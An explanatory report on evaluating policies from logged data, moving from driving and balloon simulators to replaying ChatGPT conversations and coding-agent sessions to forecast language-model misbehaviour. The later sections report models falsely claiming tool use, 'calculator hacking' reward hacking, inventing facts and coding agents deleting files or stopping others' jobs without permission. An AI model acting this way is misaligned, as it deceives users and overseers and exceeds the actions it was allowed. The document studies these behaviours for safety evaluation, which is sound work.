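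The underlying assumption can fail too. Customers who find a product out of stock may stop visiting the shop, or may buy a similar product instead, which raises demand for that product. Large orders can lengthen delivery times or bring discounts. A small retailer's orders probably have little effect on its suppliers, but Amazon's might. A policy that keeps stock close to past levels is less exposed to these problems than one that changes it sharply. The live trial gives some reassurance about changes of around 12%, but less about a policy that would cut stock in half.

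### Winds that a balloon cannot change

Loon, a company owned by Alphabet, used stratospheric balloons to provide internet access. The balloons could control only their height, so they had to find a height where the wind was blowing the right way to stay near a place on the ground. A balloon has no noticeable effect on the wind, so old wind records are a good basis for a simulator.

But the records don't include the exact wind at every place and height a new policy might visit. Bellemare and colleagues, who developed the learned controller, added random noise to the historical winds. This gave the controller a range of plausible winds to practise in, as Osprey explains in *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*. The noise also prepared it for imperfect forecasts. Greaves and Castro's later public version of the simulator, described in *The Balloon Learning Environment* (2022), gives the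 controller forecasts for all heights but the true wind only at the balloon's own height.

*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes the flights that followed. Candido was Loon's chief technology officer and had helped build the older controller. The new controller trained on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. In July 2019 it flew a balloon over Peru and stayed closer to its target than a nearby balloon using the older controller. The team then tested it over the Pacific for 39 days, with several balloons and nearly 3,000 flight hours. It kept balloons within 50 km of the target more often than the older controller and used less power, even though the team had chosen a location where the older one was known to do very well. Loon then adopted it for normal operations.

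These flights are good evidence that the simulator was accurate enough for keeping a balloon in place. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the team had put a separate safety layer around the learned controller. Osprey notes that disturbances from higher latitudes probably helped the balloons during the test, and that the controller might struggle elsewhere. An exogenous record stays valid whatever the policy does, but it can still come from a different place or season than the one where the policy will be used.

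### Three ways to replay a drive

A driving log records the road, the weather and the movements of everyone nearby. The tested car can't change the weather, but other drivers react to it by braking, making room or trying to get past. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a large driving benchmark, defines three tests that treat these reactions differently.

- In *open-loop* scoring, the policy proposes a path at each moment, and the evaluator compares it with what the human driver did. The policy never controls the car, so the next moment always follows from the human's driving.
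- In *non-reactive closed-loop* simulation, the policy drives the car while everyone else follows their recorded paths.
- In *reactive closed-loop* simulation, the policy drives, and a traffic model controls the other vehicles.

Replayed traffic doesn't react to the policy, so it can become unrealistic within seconds. Suppose a recorded car followed 20 metres behind the human driver at the same speed. If the policy drives 5 metres per second slower than the human did, the recorded car will hit it after four seconds, although a real driver would have slowed down. Replayed traffic can also make bad driving look safe. If the policy cuts in just ahead of another car, that car continues as recorded, but a real driver might have braked hard or swerved.

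### Good copies of human driving that drove badly

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports results from all three tests on 1,118 scenes from the nuPlan benchmark. All scores range from 0 to 100. The open-loop score measures how closely the policy matches the human's path over eight seconds, while the closed-loop scores reward progress and penalise collisions and leaving the road.

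| Policy | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (simple rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (extended rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The policies that best matched human driving drove worst in simulation. PDM-Open had the highest open-loop score, even though it ignores all other road users and uses only the car's own motion and the centre line of its route. This is enough to predict what a human will do most of the time, because drivers usually stay in their lane.

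When PDM-Open controls the car, each small error puts it in a slightly different position from the human's, and its next prediction starts from there. In one scene, it eventually veered off the road. The simple rule-based planner stayed on the road, although it scored badly in open loop because it took a different lane from the human.

The closed-loop scores may also favour some policies unfairly. The reactive traffic in nuPlan follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that this may give an unfair advantage to a policy based on the same formula. That can't fully explain why the simple rules beat the learned policies, because they also do so in recorded traffic. PDM-Closed has a different advantage, because it picks its manoeuvres with a scoring rule much like the benchmark's.

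In the last row of the table, the human's recorded path scored 94 in recorded traffic but 80 in reactive traffic. The car was trying to follow the same path both times, so the 14-point loss comes from the simulated drivers. Dauner and colleagues describe the recorded traffic as too aggressive, because it ignores the tested car, and the reactive traffic as too passive. Simulated traffic like this can show that a policy can't stay on the road, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often a policy would crash.

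### Better scores from recorded traffic

Newer tests score a planned path by its likely consequences instead of its distance from the human driver's path. *NAVSIM* (2024) simulates the planned path for a few seconds among recorded traffic, then checks whether the car collides, leaves the road or fails to make progress. This score agreed better with closed-loop results than the distance score did. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that the test still starts only from situations the human driver reached, so it misses errors that build up. The paper introduces NAVSIM v2, which is meant to catch some of those errors.

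*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results from NAVSIM with those from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with reactive traffic. Among seven systems, distance from the human's path did not reliably predict the closed-loop driving score. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-lowest driving score. Across eight systems with NAVSIM scores, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

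This is encouraging, but it is not yet evidence about safety. NAVSIM's collision measure alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with the driving score. SafeDrive, the system with the best collision measure, came fifth of eight in Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. Because Bench2Drive's score combines collisions with progress, a system can lose points for being slow without being dangerous, so a safety claim would need separate collision results.

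Open-loop and closed-loop results may agree more closely among systems that share a design. Waymo trained models of different sizes and found that closed-loop failures fell steadily with more computing power, as did open-loop errors (*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, 2025). Open-loop scores could therefore help a developer choose among versions of one model. *DriveE2E* (2025) suggests that difficult and varied recordings also make these scores more informative, although its open-loop and closed-loop rankings still differed.

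Other recent results show large gaps between open-loop and closed-loop performance. *Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (2025) reports a policy that reached its goal in open-loop tests at two kinds of intersection without traffic lights to protect its turn. In closed loop, the policy made only 76% of the intended progress when going straight and 45% when turning right.

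*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measured how often AutoVLA, a driving model, hit pedestrians in closed-loop tests. The rate was 36% before further training, 75% after more open-loop training, and 12% after closed-loop training. The tests used scenarios missing from the standard log, so these are not crash rates for ordinary roads. But they show that training aimed at open-loop performance can make a policy more dangerous once it controls the car.

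Two surveys draw similar conclusions. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores only as supporting evidence. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends combining at least one test on real logs with one in reactive simulation.

### Learned traffic and generated scenes

Developers can replace simple traffic rules with a model that imitates recorded drivers. Waymo's scaling study used a mixture of these simulated drivers and recorded ones. Learned drivers can react in more varied ways than a formula allows, but they reintroduce the problems of a simulator fitted to a log. Suppose people usually merge into a small gap only after another driver has waved them in, and the car's sensors miss the wave. In the log, the other driver nearly always makes room. Simulated drivers trained on that log may also make room for a policy that merges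 without being waved in, which would make the policy look safer than it is.

Waymo (2026) also introduced a world model that generates whole scenes as artificial camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light). A simulation can begin with a real event and continue with generated images, for example when a vehicle approaches in the wrong direction. A company spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the model lets Waymo explore situations its fleet has never observed. This is possible partly because the model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

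This helps test what a policy would do if it met, say, an elephant on the road. Finding a failure in such a scene is useful however rarely such scenes occur. But realistic images do not show that other road users behave realistically, or that dangerous situations occur as often as on real roads.

### Checking simulated drives against the road

Published comparisons between simulated and real driving appear to be rare. *Sim2Val* (2025) reports one, using events from road tests of a learned driving policy. For each event, the researchers replayed two seconds of the log and then simulated the next eight seconds in closed loop. Measures such as distance from the lane centre were highly correlated between the simulated and real drives. This supports using short simulations that start from real events, but the comparison does not test crash rates or longer drives, where errors have more time to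 grow.

A biased simulator can still be useful if its results correlate with real ones. *Sim2Val* combines a small number of real events with many simulated ones, using a standard technique called a *control variate*. Suppose 100 real events have an average lane error of 0.30 metres, and simulations of the same events give 0.25. If simulations of 10,000 similar events give 0.27, the original 100 were slightly easier than average. In the simplest version, the evaluator adds the difference of 0.02 to the real average and gets 0.32. The simulator's constant error of 0.05 cancels out because it affects both simulated averages, and the additional simulations make the estimate less dependent on which 100 events happened to be recorded. But the real events must come from the policy being evaluated, so that policy has to be driven on the road first.

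### What the policy can change

In all these cases, it matters how the evaluator finds out what would have followed an action that nobody took. At Yahoo!, the evaluator could use the clicks of other visitors who had been shown the missing story at random. For the warehouse, the evaluator can calculate the answer from recorded demand, and for the balloon, from recorded winds and a model of how balloons move. On the road, the answer depends on how other people would have reacted, so the evaluator has to model their behaviour.

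A single log can contain all these kinds of information. In a driving log, the car's actions affect the gap to the car behind but not the road layout. An evaluator can therefore check whether the new policy could have changed each recorded item, and how soon. If the policy brakes slightly earlier than the human driver did, the recorded traffic may be accurate enough for a second or two. In a sepsis record, treatment can affect blood pressure, organ function and survival but not the patient's age, and doctors did not choose the treatment at random.

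## Do replayed conversations predict how a new language model will behave?

When a new language model replies to a user's message from a chatbot log, its reply can't change the conversation up to that point, only what the user would do afterwards. OpenAI replays logged conversations to forecast how often an unreleased model will misbehave. Its researchers give the model the beginnings of real conversations, let it write the next reply, and count the bad replies.

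*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared such forecasts with the models' behavior after release. For GPT-5.4, the most recent model tested, 15 of 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rate. But overall the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, and in one case the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

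### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in a set-up that resembles the real product.
3. An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
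4. For each kind on the list, a language model with fixed instructions grades every reply. The share of replies that it marks as bad is the forecast.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model whether a shop is open on Sundays, and the model searched the web and answered. The team deletes that answer and lets the new model respond. If the new model falsely claims to have searched, a grader should count the reply as lying about tools.

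Let $h_i$ be one of $N$ sampled conversations, $y_i$ the new model's reply, and $g_c(h_i,y_i)$ equal to 1 if the grader finds misbehaviour of kind $c$ and 0 otherwise. The forecast is

$$\hat r_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_c(h_i,y_i),\qquad h_i\sim D_{\text{old}},\quad y_i\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_i)$$

where $D_{\text{old}}$ is the mix of conversations people had with the old model and $\pi$ is the new model. The real rate is the same average over the conversations people go on to have with the new model.

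### Why this is easier than evaluating a dose

In the terms used for sepsis, the conversation so far is the state and the reply is the action. The formula contains no importance weights because the new model writes the replies that the graders score. Reweighting the old model's replies instead would not work, because even a new model with a 98% chance of choosing the same next word at every point would reproduce a 300-word reply only about 0.2% of the time.

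The formula also leaves out $T$, the response to the action, because the graders judge the reply itself. The team therefore doesn't need to learn a reply's effects from the log, so hidden confounding of the old replies doesn't matter.

The grader's count doesn't include the harm that follows, as was also true in Festor and colleagues' replay of the AI Clinician. If a model falsely says it has finished a task, the grader counts one false claim, whether the user notices at once or relies on the missing work for a month.

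The forecast can still be wrong if people have different conversations with the new model, or if the test set-up differs from the real product. The graders can also be wrong, and the check after release may not reveal it. If a grader misses half of cases both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated earlier, but they acknowledge that the measurements may be imperfect. Detecting deception often depends on reading the model's written reasoning, which could become less informative in future models.

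### Forecasts for three releases

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026. The team could therefore forecast the behavior of each of the last three models from conversations with the one before it. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and use through OpenAI's coding product or API, so the results may not hold for those uses.

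The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content or conversations, such as harassment, help with violence, or encouragement of a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty or poor work, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have completed a task.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and which cover nine of the harmful-content categories. The other used each rate from the previous release as the forecast for the new one.

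The first test was whether the simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. In the categories that the challenging prompts cover, 13 rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases. The simulation got the direction right for 12 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so for seven (54%). Across all the categories, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes this large.

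The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the method predicted no change. Without those three, the simulation scores nine out of ten and the challenging prompts seven out of ten. Still, the simulation could detect changes in extremist content and the challenging prompts could not, which is a real advantage. Across all 27 changes, including small ones, the simulation predicted 20 correctly and the challenging prompts 16.

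### A high correlation and a simpler rival

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates over all 60 forecasts. The correlation was calculated on a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling from 1 to 2 the same as one from 100 to 200. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

These figures sound better than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 invented facts in about 322 of every 100,000 replies and gave unsafe answers about self-harm in about four. A forecaster who knows only which kinds are common and which are rare will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

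The simulation did add information in some categories, but misled in others:

| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
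| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast would have been very useful because it correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. In the last four rows, the forecast was below the old model's rate, but the actual rate rose. These errors are the most worrying for a safety claim because they make a model that got worse look like it improved.

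Williams and colleagues tested the overall comparison with a score called the *negative log-likelihood*, which measures how surprising the observed number of cases would be if the forecast were true. If the forecast is $p$ and graders find $K$ cases in $N$ replies, the score is

$$-\big[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

The simulation had a lower (better) score than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The *p*-value was 0.66, so the test does not support the claim that the simulation forecasts better overall.

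This score gives most weight to common behaviours. The simulation predicted too few invented facts, by a factor of 2.5, and this hurt its score more than its 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Its forecast of lying about tools helped its score by almost as much as the error on invented facts hurt it. The overall result therefore depends heavily on a few categories.

The simulation's error was smaller than that of the old rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. This is partly to be expected, because a forecast of no change must have a large error whenever the rate changes a lot. Developers also can't tell before release which rates will change that much. The evidence still suggests that they can use the simulation to anticipate some changes, but not that they should always prefer its estimate to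 the last known rate.

### How firm the forecasts were

The researchers registered their predictions and statistical tests in advance so that they couldn't adjust the forecasts to fit the results. They filed the first version on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. Some of the published forecasts were therefore made after the model was in use, although the team had not yet seen the results.

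Williams and colleagues later found two mistakes in their comparison figures. Correcting them made both simpler methods look better. The simulation still beat the challenging prompts (*p* = 0.047), but they say this result is not confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. With the original forecasts from March, the *p*-value for that comparison was 0.13.

The forecasts also did not work as upper limits. For GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 were too low and seven too high. Multiplying every forecast by four would have put all of them above the real rate except the one for calculator hacking. A developer who wants to claim that a behaviour will stay below some limit therefore needs a generous margin, and evidence from more than one release about how large that margin should be.

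### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a behavior that appeared with GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched. OpenAI classes this as *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what the developers wanted. For instance, a model rewarded for research during training might learn to look as if it is researching an answer.

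The habit was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT conversations over the period. They ran their automated search on simulated replies from GPT-5.1 and found that the search would have revealed the habit before release. The old conversations came from GPT-5, so replay could reveal the habit even if it was absent from the log. A simulator fitted only to GPT-5's replies would have had no basis for producing it.

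This is encouraging, but it is one success with a fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about when they ran the test. They call it limited evidence of how sensitive the search is. For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, but this assumes that the search never misses anything that appears at least ten times, which one earlier success can't establish.

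Finding a behaviour is also easier than predicting its frequency. The simulation could reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, but for GPT-5.4 it forecast only 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 35.2. Chance does not plausibly explain this gap, because 200,000 simulated replies, roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, would have produced about 70 cases at the real rate, while the forecast corresponds to three or four.

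### An imperfect copy of the product

To find out where such errors came from, the team ran another simulation after release. This time GPT-5.4 replied to the beginnings of its own real conversations. Any difference between those replies and GPT-5.4's real ones must come from the test set-up, apart from chance, since the model and the conversations are the same. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

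$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}}=\frac{r_{\text{sim}}(\text{old conversations})}{r_{\text{sim}}(\text{new conversations})}\times\frac{r_{\text{sim}}(\text{new conversations})}{\text{real rate}}$$

Both simulated rates, $r_{\text{sim}}$, are for GPT-5.4. The first ratio measures the effect of using old conversations, and the second measures the effect of the test set-up. These effects can partly cancel if one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1.

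Most of the error in the worst forecasts came from the set-up. With a perfect set-up, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the set-up must account for at least a factor of eight of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software in the real product. They say they have since fixed this. Web searches and other tools, including the browser involved in calculator hacking, are also hard to reproduce because their results change over time.

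The fault in the test set-up is easier to fix than a fault in the conversations would have been, because engineers can improve the set-up but can't know in advance what people will ask. However, the GPT-5.4 forecasts don't show how well the repaired set-up works. To show that, OpenAI would need to publish forecasts for later releases and compare them with the outcomes.

A developer can run part of this check before release by simulating the old model on its own conversations. For harassment, the simulation estimated GPT-5.2's rate at 37.6 per 100,000, but the real rate was 56.0. The developer could then assume that the simulation underestimates the new model, GPT-5.4, by the same proportion, and raise its forecast from 36.5 to about 54, closer to the real 63.4. *Sim2Val* similarly uses real drives to correct simulated ones. But across the nine categories with published figures, the developer's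 correction would have reduced the average error of the GPT-5.4 forecasts only from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4, and it can't help with a fault that affects only the new model.

The choice of conversations matters too. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than they changed between releases, although changes OpenAI made to the product in the meantime may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues sampled GPT-5.2's conversations from December and January to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour in March. They now think using only the most recent conversations would probably have been better.

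### One reply at a time

Like the open-loop driving test, replaying a logged conversation and having the new model write a single reply can't show whether small errors add up once the model is in control. Errors could add up with a chatbot. If the new model is slightly more flattering, for example, a user may confide in it more, and its later replies will then come in conversations that the old model would rarely have reached.

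GPT-5.4's own conversations contain its earlier replies and users' reactions to them, so the effect of using old conversations includes some of this build-up across turns. That effect was never larger than a factor of about 2.5, and simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments. Simulating only one reply therefore seems to be a reasonable approximation for ordinary chats with closely related models.

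It is less clear whether replayed conversations predict behaviours that develop slowly. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance three times as often as the simulation predicted. This behaviour could depend on the history between a user and a model, but the published figures don't show whether that history or the test set-up caused the gap. The team measured the real rates only from 7 to 21 days after release, so the comparison would miss habits that users take months to form.

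Behavior would be harder to forecast after a larger change in what models can do. If a new model could manage someone's email for a week, people would give it tasks that no old conversation contains. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after such a change. They also don't offer the method as a replacement for tests that deliberately provoke a model, since a random sample will probably miss very rare failures.

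### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers can't usually repeat this work, because only the developer has recent conversations and real rates of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

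Predictions from replayed WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are useful for a rough comparison, but too inaccurate to support a claim that a rate is below a strict limit.

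Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Forecasts from WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations took place more than a year before that model existed.

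For six behaviours connected with longer tasks and tools, such as claiming to work in the background, the forecast errors were about 37 times larger than for the other categories. Such tasks are rare in WildChat, where about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain only one or two user messages and 3% are just a greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When the grader couldn't see it either, the average error in forecasts of dishonesty and similar behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, although forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse. An outside group could therefore run a rough version of the test without the developer's help.

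Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies, using an OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a test with invented conversations, and the two rankings of these models were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). This agreement doesn't validate the forecasts for other companies' models, because nobody compared those forecasts with real rates. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may mostly measure common faults, such as giving in too easily to users, rather than rarer and more serious ones. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, though another OpenAI judge gave nearly the same ranking.

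Both authors also worked on the original study, so this work extends it but doesn't independently replicate it. As of December 2026, nobody outside OpenAI seems to have published a check of such forecasts against real rates. Outside criticism has also been limited. In a comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reader asked whether the conversations in which models mention being tested are also the ones that matter most for safety. The reply named tool errors and other unexpected events as one trigger for these mentions, but didn't settle how much the two sets of conversations overlap.

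### Replaying coding sessions at Anthropic

Anthropic has used replay differently, to study what its models do as coding agents, which can run commands and change files. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model in April 2026, describes a 24-hour test before staff could use the model as an agent. One of about a dozen checks replayed a week of real coding prompts from inside the company.

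The tests found no evidence that the model had harmful goals of its own, and Anthropic went ahead with internal use. But the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic says the tests did not put enough pressure on the model in long tasks, and that many of the worst behaviours were too rare to appear in a small number of sessions. A short period of testing, even with real prompts, can therefore give a favourable result and still miss important failures. The card doesn't give separate results for replay, so this case doesn't show how well replay alone performed.

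Anthropic also replayed sessions in which a model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or stopping other people's jobs. Its researchers cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had Claude Mythos Preview and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, generate the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive, but how much less depended strongly on which model had produced the transcripts.

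This is a selection effect. Suppose two equally reckless models each have a different set of 100 situations in which they act destructively half the time, and they never do so elsewhere. If researchers replay only failures collected from the first model, that model will be destructive in about half of the replays and the second model in none. Replaying the second model's failures would reverse the result. OpenAI's challenging prompts may have a similar weakness, because they come from conversations in which earlier models failed.

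Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model released in June, describes an attempt to reduce this bias. The researchers used failed sessions from several models, calculated the results separately for each source, and averaged them. In the example above, this method would correctly give both models a rate of 25%. It works less well if the new model has few recorded sessions of its own, because situations in which only that model fails will be missing.

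The researchers also let each model take up to eight actions instead of one, while another language model imitated most of the tools. Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to act destructively, and more likely than the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its destructive actions also tended to have wider effects, for example on a shared database instead of local code.

These rates come from situations where some model had already made a mistake, so they can't be used to predict how often the new model will be destructive in ordinary use. Even in those situations, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 repeated the mistake less than half the time. Anthropic's method is suited to comparing models where mistakes are most likely, but estimating how often users will encounter mistakes requires a random sample like OpenAI's.

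## Can simulated users and tools stand in for real ones, and does the agent notice?

A recorded chat stays valid until the new model has finished its reply. But an agent that edits files, runs commands or sends requests acts many times before it finishes, and each action can change what it sees next. A typical coding session can involve hundreds of tool calls, according to Williams and colleagues. Suppose a recorded coding agent ran a test, saw it fail and repaired a function. If a new model starts by deleting that function, the next recorded test result comes from code that no longer exists. Records of sepsis treatment have the same problem.

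Testing an unreleased model on live systems would give it real responses, but it could also cause the harms the test is meant to predict, such as leaking private data. Evaluators therefore have to replace the systems, and often the people too, with simulations.

### Copies, invented responses and invented users

The most reliable substitute is a restored copy of the system, such as a project's files as they were when the session began, kept in an isolated computing environment. The agent's tests really run there, so their results are right even for an edit nobody has tried before. But an evaluator can't copy other companies' websites or colleagues who answer messages.

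A language model can write the response that a tool would have returned. ToolEmu, an early example from 2023, used a language model to imitate tools so that researchers could look for risky behaviour without building each tool. Language models also simulate users, writing a customer's side of a conversation from a short description of what the customer wants. Such a simulator may never have been fitted to records of the system it imitates. Its responses then reflect general knowledge of how similar systems and people behave.

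### OpenAI's simulated coding tools

Williams and colleagues combined a restored copy with invented responses. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4. The unreleased GPT-5.5 redid the final turn of each session, while GPT-5.4 supplied the tools' responses. This tool simulator had four kinds of information:

- It had the original session, so it could give an identical tool call the recorded result and adapt the result for a similar call. It could also reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
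- It had the code as it stood at the time, and could run commands on it that needed no network or other outside system.
- It could search a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations.
- It had read-only access to network services, so it could look up what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

To test realism, the researchers showed a judge, also GPT-5.4, the shared beginning of a session and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated. Without the extra information, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had used AI agents to improve the instructions for the simulator and the judge in turn, over eight rounds, so the judge was not simply easy to fool.

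Still, the 11.6% is more informative than the 49.5%. Let $P$ be the distribution of real continuations, $Q$ the distribution of simulated ones, and $a$ the share of pairs that the judge gets right. The judge has to tell "real, simulated" from "simulated, real". These orders differ in two positions, and each position can raise the judge's accuracy above one half by at most half the total variation distance. So

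$$a\;\le\;\tfrac12+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\;\ge\;a-\tfrac12$$

With the basic simulator, the judge was right 88.4% of the time, so the distance is at least 38 percentage points. Some of that distance may come from using different models, since GPT-5.4 wrote the real continuations and GPT-5.5 wrote the simulated ones. With the improved simulator, the judge was right 50.5% of the time, and the formula gives a minimum of only half a point. The true distance could be that small, or it could be large and the judge failed to detect it. A judge that is the same model as the simulator may also share the simulator's errors about how tools behave.

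### Responses that look right and are wrong

Suppose an agent tries to overwrite code that its whole team uses. A protection rule blocks 95% of such attempts in reality, but the simulator blocks only half. "Accepted" and "rejected" both look like ordinary responses, so a judge that doesn't know the project's rules has no reason to suspect either. Yet the simulator will show ten times the real damage. If the real rule blocked half the attempts and the simulator blocked 95%, the simulator would hide most of the damage. Interventional correctness requires the right frequency of each outcome after every sequence of actions, and a realistic transcript doesn't establish that.

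The simulator is also weakest where the new model does something new. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session is less useful when the new model takes a substantially different path. An average realism score can easily hide this weakness. If the judge guessed in 99 sessions out of 100 and always spotted the simulated run in the other one, simulated runs would still fool it 49.5% of the time. The agent could have done something dangerous in that one session.

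A more useful check compares rates of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions with simulated tools, OpenAI reported that its rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. GPT-5.5 came out worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The agreement for GPT-5.4 is good evidence that the simulated tools don't greatly distort its behaviour, but weaker evidence about GPT-5.5, because a model repeating its own work will probably stay closer to the recorded path than a new model will.

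Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured how often a simulated tool gives the right reply but gets the underlying data wrong. They gave seven language models the complete data stored in a small software system, a tool call, and the tool's program code. Each model had to predict the tool's reply and any changes to the data. The researchers then compared the predictions with what the code actually did, in 400 cases from 167 systems. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the seven, had these results:

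| Changes the tool should make | Reply exactly right | Stored data exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3 to 6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 26% | 4% |

All seven models were nearly perfect at leaving the data alone when nothing should change, but much worse at updating it when a change was needed. With three to six changes to make, DeepSeek-V3.2 usually gave the agent the right reply but stored the wrong data. An agent that transferred money would see a correct confirmation but might later find the wrong balance.

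The scoring was strict, since one wrong entry failed the whole case, and some entries may depend on things the model could not know, such as the time on the computer's clock. The models also answered without extended reasoning. But they received the correct data before every prediction, whereas in a long simulation a model would have to build on its own mistakes. OpenAI's simulator avoids much of this problem for local commands because it can run them on the restored code.

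### Simulated websites, workplace tools and robots

Comparisons with real environments show that simulator errors can be large. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) tested four versions of a web agent on 150 tasks, three times each, in a learned simulator of the web and in a real browser. Depending on the version, 35.6% to 51.8% of the paired attempts succeeded only in the simulator, and 0.9% to 2.4% only in the browser. A language model judged success in the simulator. In the browser, that judge accepted 7.5% to 10.4% of runs that failed a stricter check, so lenient judging probably explains some of the gap but not most of it.

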